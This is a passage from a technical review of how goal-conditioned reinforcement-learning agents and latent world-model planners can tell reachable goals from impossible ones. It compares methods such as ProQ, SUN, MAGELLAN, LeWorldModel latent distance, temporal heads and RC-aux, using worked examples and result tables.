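The drop in impossible choices on boards the evaluator had never seen suggests that it learned general features of impossible targets instead of memorising examples. In some tests, training with targets from other episodes even reduced errors on nonexistent targets, although none of those training targets were nonexistent.

However, the same generator produced the nonexistent targets for both training and testing. A photograph of an absent cup would come from the user, and these tests do not show how the evaluator would treat a target from another source. The rules of the game also stayed the same on every board. Zhao acknowledges that the thesis's methods do not apply when the local rules change or are unknown, and would like to test the evaluator in environments with more complex features than grids. The methods also do not cover agents that cannot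 check whether they have reached a target, because the learning rule depends on that check.

Every board in the sword game also had a safe route to the reward, so the evaluator only had to reject intermediate targets, never the final goal.

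## Filtering goals by familiarity or by value: ProQ and SUN

Zhao and colleagues train their evaluator on impossible targets so that it learns to reject them. ProQ and SUN screen goals differently, and in nearly opposite ways. ProQ restricts its waypoints to states that resemble the recorded ones. SUN, which picks goals for exploration, chooses states that the agent has rarely visited but that have a high learned value, meaning that the agent can probably reach them.

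### A classifier for familiar states

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProQ, a method developed for long trips through mazes that learns only from recorded data. ProQ learns an encoder, an interval quasimetric trained much as in QRL, and a classifier ψ. The classifier gives each state a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for states that look more like the recorded ones.

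A classifier also needs negative examples, which the recordings don't contain. ProQ makes them by combining the coordinates of two recorded states. Interpolation picks a random point on the line between them, and extrapolation picks a point past one end, at most the line's length away. For recorded positions (2, 0) and (6, 0), interpolation might give (4, 0) and extrapolation (0, 0). In a maze, many of these points fall inside walls or outside the maze, but others fall in open corridors, where the negative label is wrong.

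The loss allows for these wrong labels by giving recorded states a larger weight λ:

loss = −λ · log ψ(recorded) − log(1 − ψ(interpolated)) − log(1 − ψ(extrapolated)).

Training adjusts λ until ψ is at least 1 − δ on recorded states, where δ is a small tolerance. In the experiments, λ settled at around 1,000. If recorded states have density p at some place and generated ones have density q, the loss is lowest there when

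ψ = λp / (λp + q).

Even where generated points are 100 times as common as recorded ones, the best ψ is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. Inside a wall, p is 0, so the best ψ is 0. The same is true in an open corridor missing from the recordings, if generated points fall there.

ProQ uses the classifier to place 100 waypoints. The waypoints spread out because they repel each other like electric charges, with an energy that grows as the quasimetric distance between them shrinks. A penalty of −log ψ keeps them near the recorded states. When Kobanda and colleagues removed this penalty, many waypoints drifted far outside the maze, and the planner could route trips through them.

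To plan a path, ProQ connects waypoints whose learned distance is at most 100 steps, then finds the shortest route to the goal. This limit keeps unreliable long distances out of the graph. The classifier filters out bad waypoints, but ProQ adds the user's goal to the graph without checking it with the classifier. The planning algorithm also has no step for rejecting a goal that can't be reached.

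### When familiar means reachable

Kobanda and colleagues describe the classifier as separating reachable states from unreachable ones. Their theorem supports this under strong assumptions. Every state in the region the agent can occupy must lie within a small distance ε of a recorded state, and the generated negatives must cover the surroundings just as densely. The theorem then guarantees that

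- ψ is at least 1 − δ − Cε for every state in the region, and
- ψ is at most δ̄ + Cε for every point that is at least η away from all recorded states, up to a maximum distance.

Here C limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the state changes, and δ̄ is the classifier's highest output on any generated point at least η away from the data. Kobanda and colleagues report that training makes δ̄ small in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

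The recordings must also be dense compared with the thickness of the walls. If ψ has to fall from 0.95 to 0.05 over a distance of 0.1, C must be at least 9. If every state then has a recorded neighbour within 0.01, the theorem can guarantee an output of 0.86 for reachable states. If the nearest recorded neighbour may be 0.1 away, the guarantee drops to 0.05, which is useless.

The density assumption rules out reachable but unfamiliar states. It is plausible for the mazes in the experiments, where each state is a two-dimensional position and each data set has a million transitions. Kobanda and colleagues acknowledge that the number of negatives needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that lines between recorded states don't cover the whole space around them. Interpolating between camera images would produce something like a double exposure, and a classifier could learn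 to reject such images but still accept a sharp photograph of a cup that isn't there.

In the largest maze, ProQ reached 92% of goals with long recordings and 99% with short ones, compared with 68% and 50% for QRL. Plots of the classifier's output followed the walls closely. In the teleport maze, where some outcomes are random, ProQ reached 43% and 35% of goals, slightly below GCIVL's 45% and 44%, and the waypoints were spread less evenly. The experiments measured whether the agent reached ordinary benchmark goals, so they don't show how often the classifier would wrongly accept or reject a goal.

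The classifier also ignores where the agent is, so only ProQ's quasimetric could detect that the agent can no longer reach a familiar state, such as A after the drop to C.

### SUN and the zero-value theorem

SUN starts from the agent's current state. It scores a candidate goal g by

score(s, g) = V(s, g) / n(g),

where n(g) is the number of times the agent has visited g. V(s, g) is the average of γ^H from the successor distance, where H is the number of steps until arrival. The agent draws 256 candidates from the states it has visited and pursues the one with the highest score.

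The theorem in *SUN* states that if no policy in the class considered can ever reach g from s, then V(s, g) is 0, and so is the score for any n(g) above zero. An attempt contributes γ^H to the average only if it reaches g, which has probability zero under these policies, so the average is 0 and remains 0 when divided by the visit count. The agent's current state always has a value of 1 and thus a positive score, so an unreachable goal can never have the highest score if the current state is among the candidates.

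The theorem needs neither certain outcomes nor a finite world.

With an exact value, the score mostly works as a filter. The agent prefers a goal d steps away to its current state if

d < log(n(s) / n(g)) / log(1/γ).

With γ = 0.99, a goal with half as many visits as the current state ranks above it if the goal is less than about 69 steps away. For a goal with a tenth as many visits, the limit is about 229 steps. At the distances in most of the experiments, the agent would therefore rank reachable goals mainly by rarity.

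### What changes with a learned value

The theorem holds for the true value, but the agent has only a network's estimate, and dividing by the visit count n(g) can magnify a small error. Suppose the network gives an unreachable state a value of 0.02 instead of 0, and the agent has visited that state once. That state scores 0.02, while a neighbouring state with a correct value of 0.99 and 100 visits scores 0.0099, so the agent chooses the unreachable state as its goal.

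The theorem doesn't help with goals the agent has never visited, because the formula divides by the visit count, which is zero. If the designer replaces the count with 1, the score is just the value the network extrapolates. SUN avoids this problem by drawing candidates only from visited states, so it can't propose new ones. Its candidates are all real states, but some may be unreachable from the agent's current state.

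*SUN* tests this in two grid worlds small enough for the experimenters to know exactly which goals are reachable. In one, the agent starts each episode in one of three unconnected rooms. It starts in the third room only 5% of the time, so the states there stay rare and look attractive as goals. An agent that starts in another room can never reach them, but a classifier like ProQ's would accept them all because they are familiar from earlier episodes.

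The other world has a room that the agent can enter but not leave. Random movements near the entrance can push the agent in, and its current goal may then become unreachable. SUN therefore has the agent pick another goal if the current goal's value drops below what it was when the agent chose it. If values were exact and outcomes certain, an agent following the best route would never switch goals, because the value would rise with every step.

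Averaged over both worlds, SUN picked unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as an agent that chose goals by rarity alone. It picked them mostly early in training, while the value was still inaccurate. An agent that chose by value alone always picked the state it was already in, so it never picked an unreachable goal. In MountainCar, where the candidates were usually reachable, choosing by rarity alone worked well.

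When the same layers processed both the agent's state and the goal, the network gave nonzero values to goals that looked close but were unreachable. Separate layers for states and goals made the values much more accurate, especially in the grid worlds. Training also included random goals from the agent's past experience, which produced many pairs of states in different rooms. The low error rate therefore applies to the kind of goals the network had trained on.

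### Familiar but blocked, new but reachable

The two tests fail on different goals:

| Goal | Reachable? | Familiarity test | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for an agent at B | Yes | Accepts | High if the data include the move back to A |
| A, for an agent at C | No | Wrongly accepts | Low if training paired C with A |
| A corridor missing from the data | Yes | Probably rejects, wrongly | Extrapolated |
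| A point inside a wall | No | Rejects if training included similar negatives | Extrapolated |

A familiarity test can't detect when a goal is unreachable only from certain starting states, and it wrongly flags reachable places as unreachable when they are new. A value test can account for the starting state, but it relies on extrapolation where data are missing. Two familiar states can also form an unfamiliar pair, such as a start where the agent has only the sword and a goal where it has only the shield, so checking each state separately doesn't show whether the value is reliable.

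One way to try to avoid extrapolation is to reject every goal that the agent has not yet reached. An appendix to *SUN* points out that a test based on average past returns does this, because the average is zero both for impossible goals and for reachable goals that the agent has never tried. The appendix instead proposes accepting a goal only if a chain of observed moves leads to it from the start. Each move was observed, so the chain has a positive probability, and the test never accepts an unreachable goal.

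However, the test can keep excluding a reachable state forever. Suppose one action moves the agent to a new state and another leaves it where it is. If the agent tries only the second action, it never observes a move to the new state, so the test keeps excluding that state. The agent needs some other reason to try the first action. The original version of AdaGoal, an earlier exploration method, makes the opposite error. It starts with optimistic distances that let every goal through, then gradually discards goals that turn out to be too far away.

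### What disagreement between networks reveals

Another way to detect unreliable estimates is to train several networks and compare their predictions. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) used such an ensemble to build a graph of states the agent had visited. Each network predicted a histogram of distances, much like the evaluator of Zhao and colleagues. The planner connected two states if the predicted distance was below a cut-off, then searched for the shortest path.

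Even rare errors cause serious problems in a graph. A thousand states form about a million ordered pairs, so one error per 100,000 pairs produces about ten false connections. Eysenbach and colleagues call these "wormholes", because the planner behaves as if the agent could teleport through them. A shortest-path search tends to use wormholes, since they make routes look short. Combining the predictions of several networks reduced the problem and was crucial for planning from images. It made little difference whether the planner used the average or the largest predicted distance.

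If the graph contained no path to the goal, the agent didn't stop but simply headed for the goal with its ordinary policy.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a sign that the networks haven't learned enough, and it should shrink as they train on relevant data. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) distinguishes this uncertainty from randomness in the environment, which disagreement isn't meant to measure. Low disagreement doesn't mean that a goal is reachable, because the networks can agree that it is far away. They can also agree on a wrong answer, such as a short path through a wall, if they all learned from the same data.

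How well disagreement between models tracks their errors can depend on the data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five trained copies of a world model had a correlation of 0.678 with prediction error on data like that from the task policy, but only 0.027 on data from random behaviour. A score that combined disagreement with closeness to the training data ranked the errors better overall than disagreement alone. The errors were in predicted image features rather than distances, but an ensemble of distance networks could have the same weakness.

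Disagreement also can't reveal a change that the networks don't observe. *Nothing to Disagree About* considers an ensemble that receives only the first image and a list of planned actions. If something shoves an object halfway through, neither input changes, so the predictions and their disagreement stay the same.

The version of AdaGoal tested in *SUN* picks the goal on which its four value networks disagree most, and it kept picking unreachable goals throughout training. Visiting a reachable goal soon settles the disagreement, but every network has to learn from repeated failures that an unreachable goal has a value of zero, and each failed attempt can take a whole episode.

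A safer rule is to gather more information when the networks disagree. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) applies such a rule to a humanoid robot that may reach states from which it cannot recover. During exploration, the robot avoids a state only if the predicted risk of failure is high and the uncertainty is low. It seeks out states with high uncertainty. A similar rule for goals would reject a goal only when the networks agree that it is unreachable, and would report the reachability of an unfamiliar goal as unknown.

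### Learning which goals are impossible in a text world

A language model may be able to generalise to unfamiliar goals from the meaning of the words that describe them. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world where each goal combines an instruction with a list of four objects in the scene. To grow a lion, for example, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to a baby lion. This takes at least 10 actions, and the agent is allowed 15.

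In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible. Some instructions named an object that was not in the scene, and others asked for something that could never be done, such as growing a desk. In harder cases, the scene lacked something the agent needed along the way, such as water or a plant. The agent could see every object in the scene, so it had enough information to recognise the impossible goals once it had learned the rules.

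The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters. A separately trained copy of the model read each goal and predicted the agent's chance of success. This copy learned from the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes, without labels for impossible goals. The agent mostly practised goals whose predicted chance had changed recently. The predicted chance for an impossible goal stays near zero, so the agent seldom chose one except in the random choices, which still made up 20% of the total late in training.

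With 25,000 training goals and 500,000 episodes, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goals. No other method managed this without groups of goals drawn up by experts. Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals absent from training:

| Possible goals | Average error, MAGELLAN | Average error, separate record for each goal |
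|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The method with separate records predicts zero for every new goal, which gives no error on carnivores only because its agent never learned to grow them. A method that used the experts' groups, including one for all impossible goals, had a mean error of 0.09.

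All these errors are for possible goals, so they don't show how often MAGELLAN would mistake an impossible goal for a possible one. The evidence on impossible goals comes from maps of the model's embeddings, where by the end of training these goals lay apart from the others and tended to group by which object was missing. The model therefore seems to have learned some of the reasons goals fail. Its original language knowledge was not enough for this task. When Gaven and colleagues kept the predictor's language model fixed, the agent stopped progressing after it learned to grow plants.

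MAGELLAN predicts what the agent can do now, which is not always what is possible. When the agent had learned only to grasp objects, the possible goals of growing herbivores and carnivores lay among the impossible ones on the map. Most moved away from the impossible goals as the agent learned. At the end of training, the model still placed a few possible carnivore goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them.

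## Predicted steps in place of image-embedding distance: LeWorldModel in TwoRoom

Unlike MAGELLAN's agent, which reads text, a planner that works from camera images usually judges its progress by latent distance, the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. Latent distance takes no extra training, so it would be a convenient warning of unreachable goals if it kept growing as goals became harder to reach. In LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues' world model, it stops growing well before goals become hard to reach.

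### How LeWorldModel learns

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. Its encoder turns each image into an embedding of 192 numbers. Training minimises

(squared distance between predicted and actual next embedding) + λ · (deviation of the embeddings from a Gaussian).

With the first term alone, an encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every image the same embedding. The second term prevents this by pushing the distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions. Neither term depends on how many steps apart two distant states are.

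TwoRoom is a simple test world in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door in the dividing wall. It was the easiest of the four tasks that Maes and colleagues tried, yet LeWorldModel did worse there than two other world models. The researchers suggest that a world with so little variety can't easily fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian.

Maes and colleagues also measured the model's surprise, the gap between the predicted and the observed future. Surprise rose sharply when they teleported an object in the middle of a recording. It can be used to detect an impossible event that has just happened, but not an impossible goal before the first action, because there is no outcome yet to compare with the prediction.

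### Latent distance flattens, then falls

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of TwoRoom goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The predictor probably did not cause this drop. When Singh ran it 75 steps ahead on real recordings, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looks more than 25 steps ahead.

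Singh then tested the cost that the planner minimises. The test took images of recorded positions, encoded them, and compared the latent distance with the true distance for 7,140 pairs:

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.12 |
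| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | negative |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | negative |

Latent distance follows true distance closely only within about 20 units. It is nearly flat from about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so an agent far from its goal can reduce the latent distance by moving away. Consistent with this, 26 of the 37 failed attempts on the 100-step goals ended further from the goal than they began, at a median of 1.41 times the original distance. Latent distance flattens and falls in the same way with the weights released by Maes and colleagues, so the problem isn't specific to the reproduction.

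A warning based on latent distance would reject some reachable goals and could accept unreachable ones. Every position in TwoRoom is reachable, but a rule that rejects latent distances above 20 would reject a typical goal 100 units away and accept a typical goal 200 units away. The rule would also accept a goal in a sealed room 30 units away if the encoder treats it like any other position at that range, since its latent distance would be about 18.5.

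### Why the distance levels off

Singh leaves the cause open. The Gaussian term offers a partial explanation, which a formula from Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, helps to show. For pairs of states k steps apart in the same recording,

average squared latent distance = B(k) − 2q(k),

where B(k) depends on the two groups of states separately and q(k) measures how strongly the paired embeddings vary together. If the embeddings fill a standard Gaussian in 192 dimensions, B is 2 × 192 = 384. As k grows, the two states have less and less to do with each other, so q shrinks towards zero. The distance then levels off at √384, or about 19.6, close to the plateau in Singh's table. Any two unrelated images from the training distribution would be about that far apart, whether or not the agent could get from one to the other.

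In *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning*, Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues (2026) also blame regularisers of this type. They show that pushing embeddings towards the same spread in every direction tends to distort the travel times that latent distance could otherwise represent.

But the Gaussian term can't be the whole explanation. Singh measured two other copies of LeWorldModel, and in both, latent distance kept rising between 80 and 300 units, by 35% and 39%. These copies reached 66% and 80% of the 100-step goals, although the one that reached 80% had the largest one-step prediction error of any copy for which Singh reports one. Choosing the copy with the lowest prediction error would therefore have selected a poor planner. These two copies differed from the others in several training settings at once, and each copy came from a single training run, so the comparison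 doesn't show which setting matters.

Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, explain failures in this kind of planner differently. A planner often scores the end of a plan but executes only the first part before planning again, so the score applies to a point in the plan that the agent never reaches. In their tests, scoring the last step that the agent will execute repaired planning in TwoRoom. Singh's planner executed each plan in full, so this mismatch can't explain its failures.

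### The same test on other image representations

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested latent distance more directly and widely. They linked recorded frames into a graph in which one hop is about five steps. For a state h hops from a goal, they took two neighbouring states, one closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether the closer one also had the smaller latent distance to the goal, which guessing would get right half the time.

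| Task | Correct one hop from the goal | Correct six hops from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 99% | 50% |
| Medium point maze | 99% | 59% |
| Pushing a block (PushT) | 91% | 74% |

In TwoRoom, latent distance therefore doesn't indicate which way to go about 30 steps from the goal. Sakib and colleagues repeated the test in the two navigation tasks with six image representations, including large pretrained vision networks and plain pixels. All six were reliable at one hop but fell to between 50% and 65% by the sixth hop. Plain pixels involve no training, so the way LeWorldModel learns can't be the only cause. Sakib and colleagues attribute the decline to comparing whole images when walls and corridors separate the two places. Training LeWorldModel for ten epochs instead of one barely helped.

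They also found that in robot-arm tasks, moving only the robot's hand by 5 cm changed the latent distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object out of place, because the arm fills more of the image. A goal image with the arm in a familiar pose might therefore be close in latent distance even if the object could never reach the position shown.

Their remedy, Graph Anchors, uses latent distance only at short range. It links recorded frames in a graph, and the planner finds the shortest path through the graph to the goal, then aims for a frame a few hops ahead. On medium-maze goals 200 steps away, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 13% to 85%. Latent distance is symmetric, but path length in the graph can depend on direction, because links within a recording run only forward. Links between similar frames from different recordings run both ways.

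When the graph contains no path to the goal, the planner in Graph Anchors aims straight at the goal image, much as the agent of Eysenbach and colleagues did. It doesn't use the missing path as a warning that the goal may be unreachable, though it could. It represents the goal in the graph by the most similar recorded frame, so a photograph of a cup that isn't there would get a path to some other scene.

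### Predicting steps instead

LeWorldModel's embeddings still contain the information that latent distance loses. Singh fitted a linear formula that estimates the agent's position from an embedding with an average error of 1.7 units. The distance between two decoded positions can then replace latent distance as the planner's cost. This works in TwoRoom because a position is two coordinates, but few environments have a state that simple.

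Singh's other replacement, the temporal head, is a small network that predicts how many steps apart two embeddings are, without needing positions. Each training pair comes from a single recording and is labelled with the number of frames between the two embeddings. The head gives the same answer in both directions. On recordings it had not seen, its average error was 12.8 frames.

To check whether the head had learned about the wall, Singh compared pairs of positions equally far apart in space, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. For pairs 40 to 60 units apart, the head predicted an average of 35 steps within a room and 45 across the wall. These are the results over all distances, with the success rate that each cost gave the planner:

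| Cost | Change in cost for crossing the wall | Success on goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% |
| Temporal head | +24% | 98% |

All three rows used the same encoder, predictor and search procedure. Singh concludes that a planning cost should measure reachability rather than closeness in space. Both replacements clearly outperformed latent distance. The temporal head succeeded in 37 of the 38 attempts where its outcome differed from that of latent distance. The evidence for reachability over spatial closeness is weaker, because it consists of 49 successes against 44 out of 50, in one world and with one trained model.

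The head's predictions are also closer to on-policy distances than to optimal ones. With a budget of 50 steps, the planner reached 92% of the goals that the recorded agent had taken 100 steps to reach. A check that compared the recorded 100 steps with the budget would have rejected all of these goals. A check that used the head's predictions might also have wrongly rejected many of them, since those predictions averaged 54 steps within a room and 69 across the wall for positions 80 to 100 units apart.

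The greater worry is that the head may fail to recognise unreachable goals. No recording in the data is longer than 101 frames, so every label is at most 100 steps, and as with hindsight relabelling, the training pairs include no unreachable goals. The head therefore has no training that would make it predict a number far outside the range of ordinary trips. It learned to predict more steps for goals across the wall from trips through the door. If someone closed the door, the correct distance to those goals would be infinite, but the head might still predict 45 steps. Singh tested the head only on goals from the recordings, all of which were reachable.

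### When the head reads imagined states

The temporal head did much worse with the weights that Maes and colleagues released. With these weights, latent distance reached 14% of the 100-step goals, a version of the temporal head reached 34%, and decoded positions reached 70%.

Singh traces this to a difference between training and planning. The head learns from embeddings of real images, but the planner asks it about imagined states, which the predictor produces. With the reproduction's accurate predictor, the two were nearly interchangeable. The released weights had a one-step prediction error about 3.5 times as large, and their imagined states drifted away from anything the head had seen:

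| Weights and training of the head | Error on real states (frames) | Error on imagined states (frames) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, real states only | 12.47 | 12.86 | 3% |
| Released weights, real states only | 10.37 | 18.04 | 74% |
| Released weights, real and imagined states | 7.37 | 8.21 | 11% |

The head in the last row achieved the 34% success rate. Training on imagined states removed most of the increase in error, but the head still performed far worse than the simpler cost. Singh attributes this to a linear formula degrading more gently than a neural network on unfamiliar inputs.

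This drift affects some warnings more than others. A check before the first action can avoid the predictor's errors by comparing the current image with the goal image, since both are real. But an agent that checks whether any of its plans would bring the goal within reach has to evaluate the imagined end of each plan. With the first head on the released weights, those estimates would be off by 18 frames on average. A goal image unlike the training data could cause similar errors even in the simpler check, because the head would again receive an embedding unlike those it was trained on.

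### Learning the order of states

Yu and Ye's method, Time-to-Goal, published in November 2026, learns only which states are further apart in time. It also keeps LeWorldModel frozen. Training takes three states from one recording: an anchor, a near state some steps later and a far state later still. A small network f maps each embedding to a new one, and the distance and loss are

d(a, b) = α · ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ and loss = max(0, 1 + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far)),

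where α is a learned scale. The loss is zero once the far state is at least 1 further from the anchor than the near state.

The planner's success rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, averaged over four navigation and manipulation tasks. Yu and Ye also compared pairs of states about 90 to 115 steps from the same goal, with five steps between the two. Latent distance ranked 53% of the pairs correctly in an ant maze and 50% in a world of four rooms. Time-to-Goal ranked 68% and 62% correctly, which still leaves about a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

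Time-to-Goal's output is not a number of steps, which is a disadvantage when it is used as a warning. The loss fixes only an order and a minimum gap, so a user would have to find a threshold for each trained network. Its training states also all come from within single recordings, so the training includes no unreachable pairs.

Its distance is also symmetric, so in the four-state world it would make the same error as LAN at the ledge, placing A near C even though the agent can't climb back.

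Hauri and colleagues use a symmetric distance that would make the opposite error at the ledge. Their project page, *Commute-Time World Models*, defines the commute time between two states as the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. C is one step from B, but nothing leads back from C to B, so the exact commute time from B to C is infinite. Their guarantee assumes that moves are reversible, which excludes ledges.

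*How Long, Not How Close*, by Moukheiber, Xue and Chen (October 2026), introduces TEMPO, which Sakib and colleagues list among the methods that learn temporal distances. The paper's subtitle calls the distance a metric. Strictly speaking, a metric is symmetric, but researchers in this field sometimes use the word for one-way distances too.

### A cost with a direction

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, which first appeared in July as *Temporal-Distance JEPA*, use a cost that can differ between the way there and the way back:

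d(s, g) = ‖p(s) − p(g)‖ + maxₖ max(0, rₖ(s) − rₖ(g)),

where p and r are learned features of the embeddings. The first part is symmetric, and the second counts only features that are larger at s than at g. Both parts obey the triangle inequality, so d is a quasimetric on the embeddings.

Unlike Singh's head and Time-to-Goal, this cost is trained together with the world model. For two states in the same recording, the target is the number of steps from the earlier to the later one. For states from different recordings, training raises the cost until it reaches a fixed margin, much as MadDist does with random pairs. Bai and Xiong acknowledge that some of these pairs are reachable. In TwoRoom all of them are reachable, so the network can learn from the margin that two states are far apart, but not that a trip is impossible.

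They checked the cost against the fewest actions needed in TwoRoom, which they computed on a fine grid for 2,048 pairs of states and goals. For each goal, they measured how well each cost ranked 16 starting points:

| Cost | Average rank correlation with the fewest actions |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between true positions | 0.81 |
| Progress-JEPA, learned cost | 0.71 |
| RC-aux, trained to judge reachability within a step budget, latent distance | 0.62 |
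| LeWorldModel, latent distance | 0.37 |
| Progress-JEPA, latent distance | 0.28 |

The learned cost ranks starting points far better than latent distance does, but straight-line distance ranks them better still. TwoRoom is therefore a weak test of whether a cost has learned about walls, since a cost that ignores the wall can score 0.81.

Making the learned cost depend on direction seems to help when the agent pushes a block. On PushT, the full version succeeded 69% of the time and a symmetric version 55%, with one training run each. Latent distance from the same full model did better than either, at about 85%, even though the learned cost followed the number of recorded steps more closely. Most failures with the learned cost came after the agent had touched the block, when small errors in position matter. A warning that a goal is unreachable does not need that precision, so these success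 rates are weak evidence of how well the learned cost would work as a warning. Testing that would require goals the agent cannot reach, and all the goals in Bai and Xiong's experiments were reachable.

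## Reachability within a fixed number of steps: RC-aux

A network can predict whether the agent can reach a goal within a given number of steps, rather than how many steps it needs. For an unreachable goal, the correct output is then 0 (no) at every step limit, whereas the number of steps needed is infinite. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add such a network to LeWorldModel in *Predictive but Not Plannable*. They call the method RC-aux, for "reachability-correction auxiliary objective".

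A step budget also separates travel time from the chance of arrival. The successor distance combines the two, so at γ = 0.99 it is almost the same for a 690-step trip that always arrives and for the one-in-a-thousand jump. With a budget of 690 steps, the chance of arriving is 1 for the trip and 0.001 for the jump.

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, had already trained a network to estimate this chance, using one recorded move at a time:

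P(s, a, g, h) = average over next states s′ of the highest P(s′, a′, g, h − 1) for any action a′.

Here P is the chance of reaching g from s within h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. It is 1 if s is already the goal and 0 if the steps run out first. Naderian and colleagues prove that the exact P never falls as h grows. They also give examples of using it to judge reachability for a simulated car that can't move sideways.

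This rule can combine recordings. If one recording contains the move from A to B and another the drop from B to C, the rule gives a chance of 1 for getting from A to C in two steps. RC-aux takes its labels directly from single recordings, which is simpler but can't combine them in this way.

### How RC-aux labels its training pairs

The reachability head is a small network R(z, z′, h). It takes the embedding of a state, the embedding of a target and a budget h, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. RC-aux trains it on these pairs:

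| Training pair | Label |
|---|---|
| An earlier and a later state from one recording, with a budget that covers the steps between them | Reachable |
| The same kind of pair, with a budget that is too small | Unreachable |
| States from two different recordings, with any budget | Unreachable |
| An imagined state and a later real state from the same recording | Reachable if the budget covers the steps between them |

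Singh found that the temporal head became much less accurate on states imagined by an inaccurate predictor. The pairs with imagined states address this problem. RC-aux produces its imagined states by running the world model on recorded actions, but during planning the head receives states imagined from action sequences generated by the planner, and those states may look different.

The pairs with too small a budget, which Li and colleagues call temporal hard negatives, force the head to use the budget. Without them, every pair from one recording would be labelled reachable and every pair from two recordings unreachable. The head could then ignore the budget and fit all the labels by recognising whether two images come from the same recording, perhaps from the lighting or the background. With the hard negatives, two states six steps apart are labelled unreachable at a budget of 3 and reachable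 at a budget of 10, so the head can't fit both labels from the embeddings alone.

This doesn't remove the shortcut entirely. A head could still fit every label by classifying a target as reachable only if it comes from the same recording and the budget is large enough. It might then classify a goal image taken on another day as unreachable, even if the agent could easily reach what it shows. The benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal this error, because most of them take the goal image from 25 steps after the starting image in the same recording.

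### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a recording shows a robot wandering for 30 steps between two places that are only 8 steps apart, and no recording contains the short route. RC-aux then wrongly labels the pair unreachable for every budget from 8 to 29 steps.

A reachable label, by contrast, is always correct if actions have deterministic outcomes, because the recording shows a trip that fits the budget. Label errors therefore lead towards calling reachable goals unreachable, rather than the reverse. Li and colleagues bound these errors. If the shortest recorded trip between two states is never more than c times as long as the best possible one, and it exceeds the budget h, then the true distance is more than h/c. In the example, c is 30/8, or 3.75, so an unreachable label at a budget of 10 guarantees only that the trip takes at least three steps.

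RC-aux can mislabel pairs of states from different recordings at any step budget. Suppose one recording shows a robot driving from a desk to a doorway, and another shows a robot driving from the doorway to a sofa. A robot could follow the first route and then the second, but RC-aux labels the sofa unreachable from the desk even with a budget of 1,000 steps. QRL would treat the sofa as reachable based on the same two recordings.

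Conflicting labels also distort the score. Li and colleagues show that the best score for a pair is the share of its labels that are positive. For example, training might include ten pairs showing the same two places, 8 steps apart, at a budget of 10. Two of the pairs are labeled reachable because both places come from the same recording, and the other eight are labeled unreachable because they combine different recordings. The best score is then 0.2, although the agent can always make the trip. The score depends on how often training mixes recordings, so a user can't read it as the agent's chance of success.

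In the four-state world, suppose every recording goes from A to B to C. Pairing C from one recording with A from another gives the head a correct example of an impossible trip, from C to A, which hindsight relabelling could not supply. But the same procedure also labels the trip from B to A impossible, even though it takes one step.

Yang and Pajarinen handle this by subtracting the penalty that reachable pairs are expected to add. If η is the assumed share of random pairs that are reachable, the part of their loss that pushes scores down is

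average of −log(1 − score) over random pairs − η · average of −log(1 − score) over pairs known to be reachable,

with a floor at zero. RC-aux has no such correction. Adding one would also require a separate η for each budget, since more pairs are reachable within 50 steps than within 5.

### A discount for promising plans

The planner draws candidate plans of H steps and imagines where each would lead, as in LeWorldModel. For every imagined state along the way, the head scores whether the agent could reach the goal from there in the steps that remain. The plan's score is the highest of these:

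R(plan) = max over k from 1 to H − 1 of R(imagined state after k steps, goal, H − k).

The planner then picks the plan with the lowest cost,

cost = squared latent distance at the end of the plan × max(m, 1 − λ · R(plan)),

where λ sets the size of the discount and m is a small number that keeps the cost above zero. With λ = 0.35, the value in three of the five tasks, a plan with a score of 1 gets a 35% discount. Suppose one plan ends at a squared latent distance of 100 and has a score of 0, while another ends at 140 and has a score of 1. Their costs are 100 and 91, so the planner picks the second.

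The method can rank plans but cannot reject a goal, because a plan with a low score only loses the discount and incurs no penalty. If the goal is impossible and every plan correctly scores 0, all costs equal the plain latent distances, and the agent heads for whatever looks most like the goal. The agent would pick the same plan if every plan wrongly scored 1, since all costs would shrink by the same factor.

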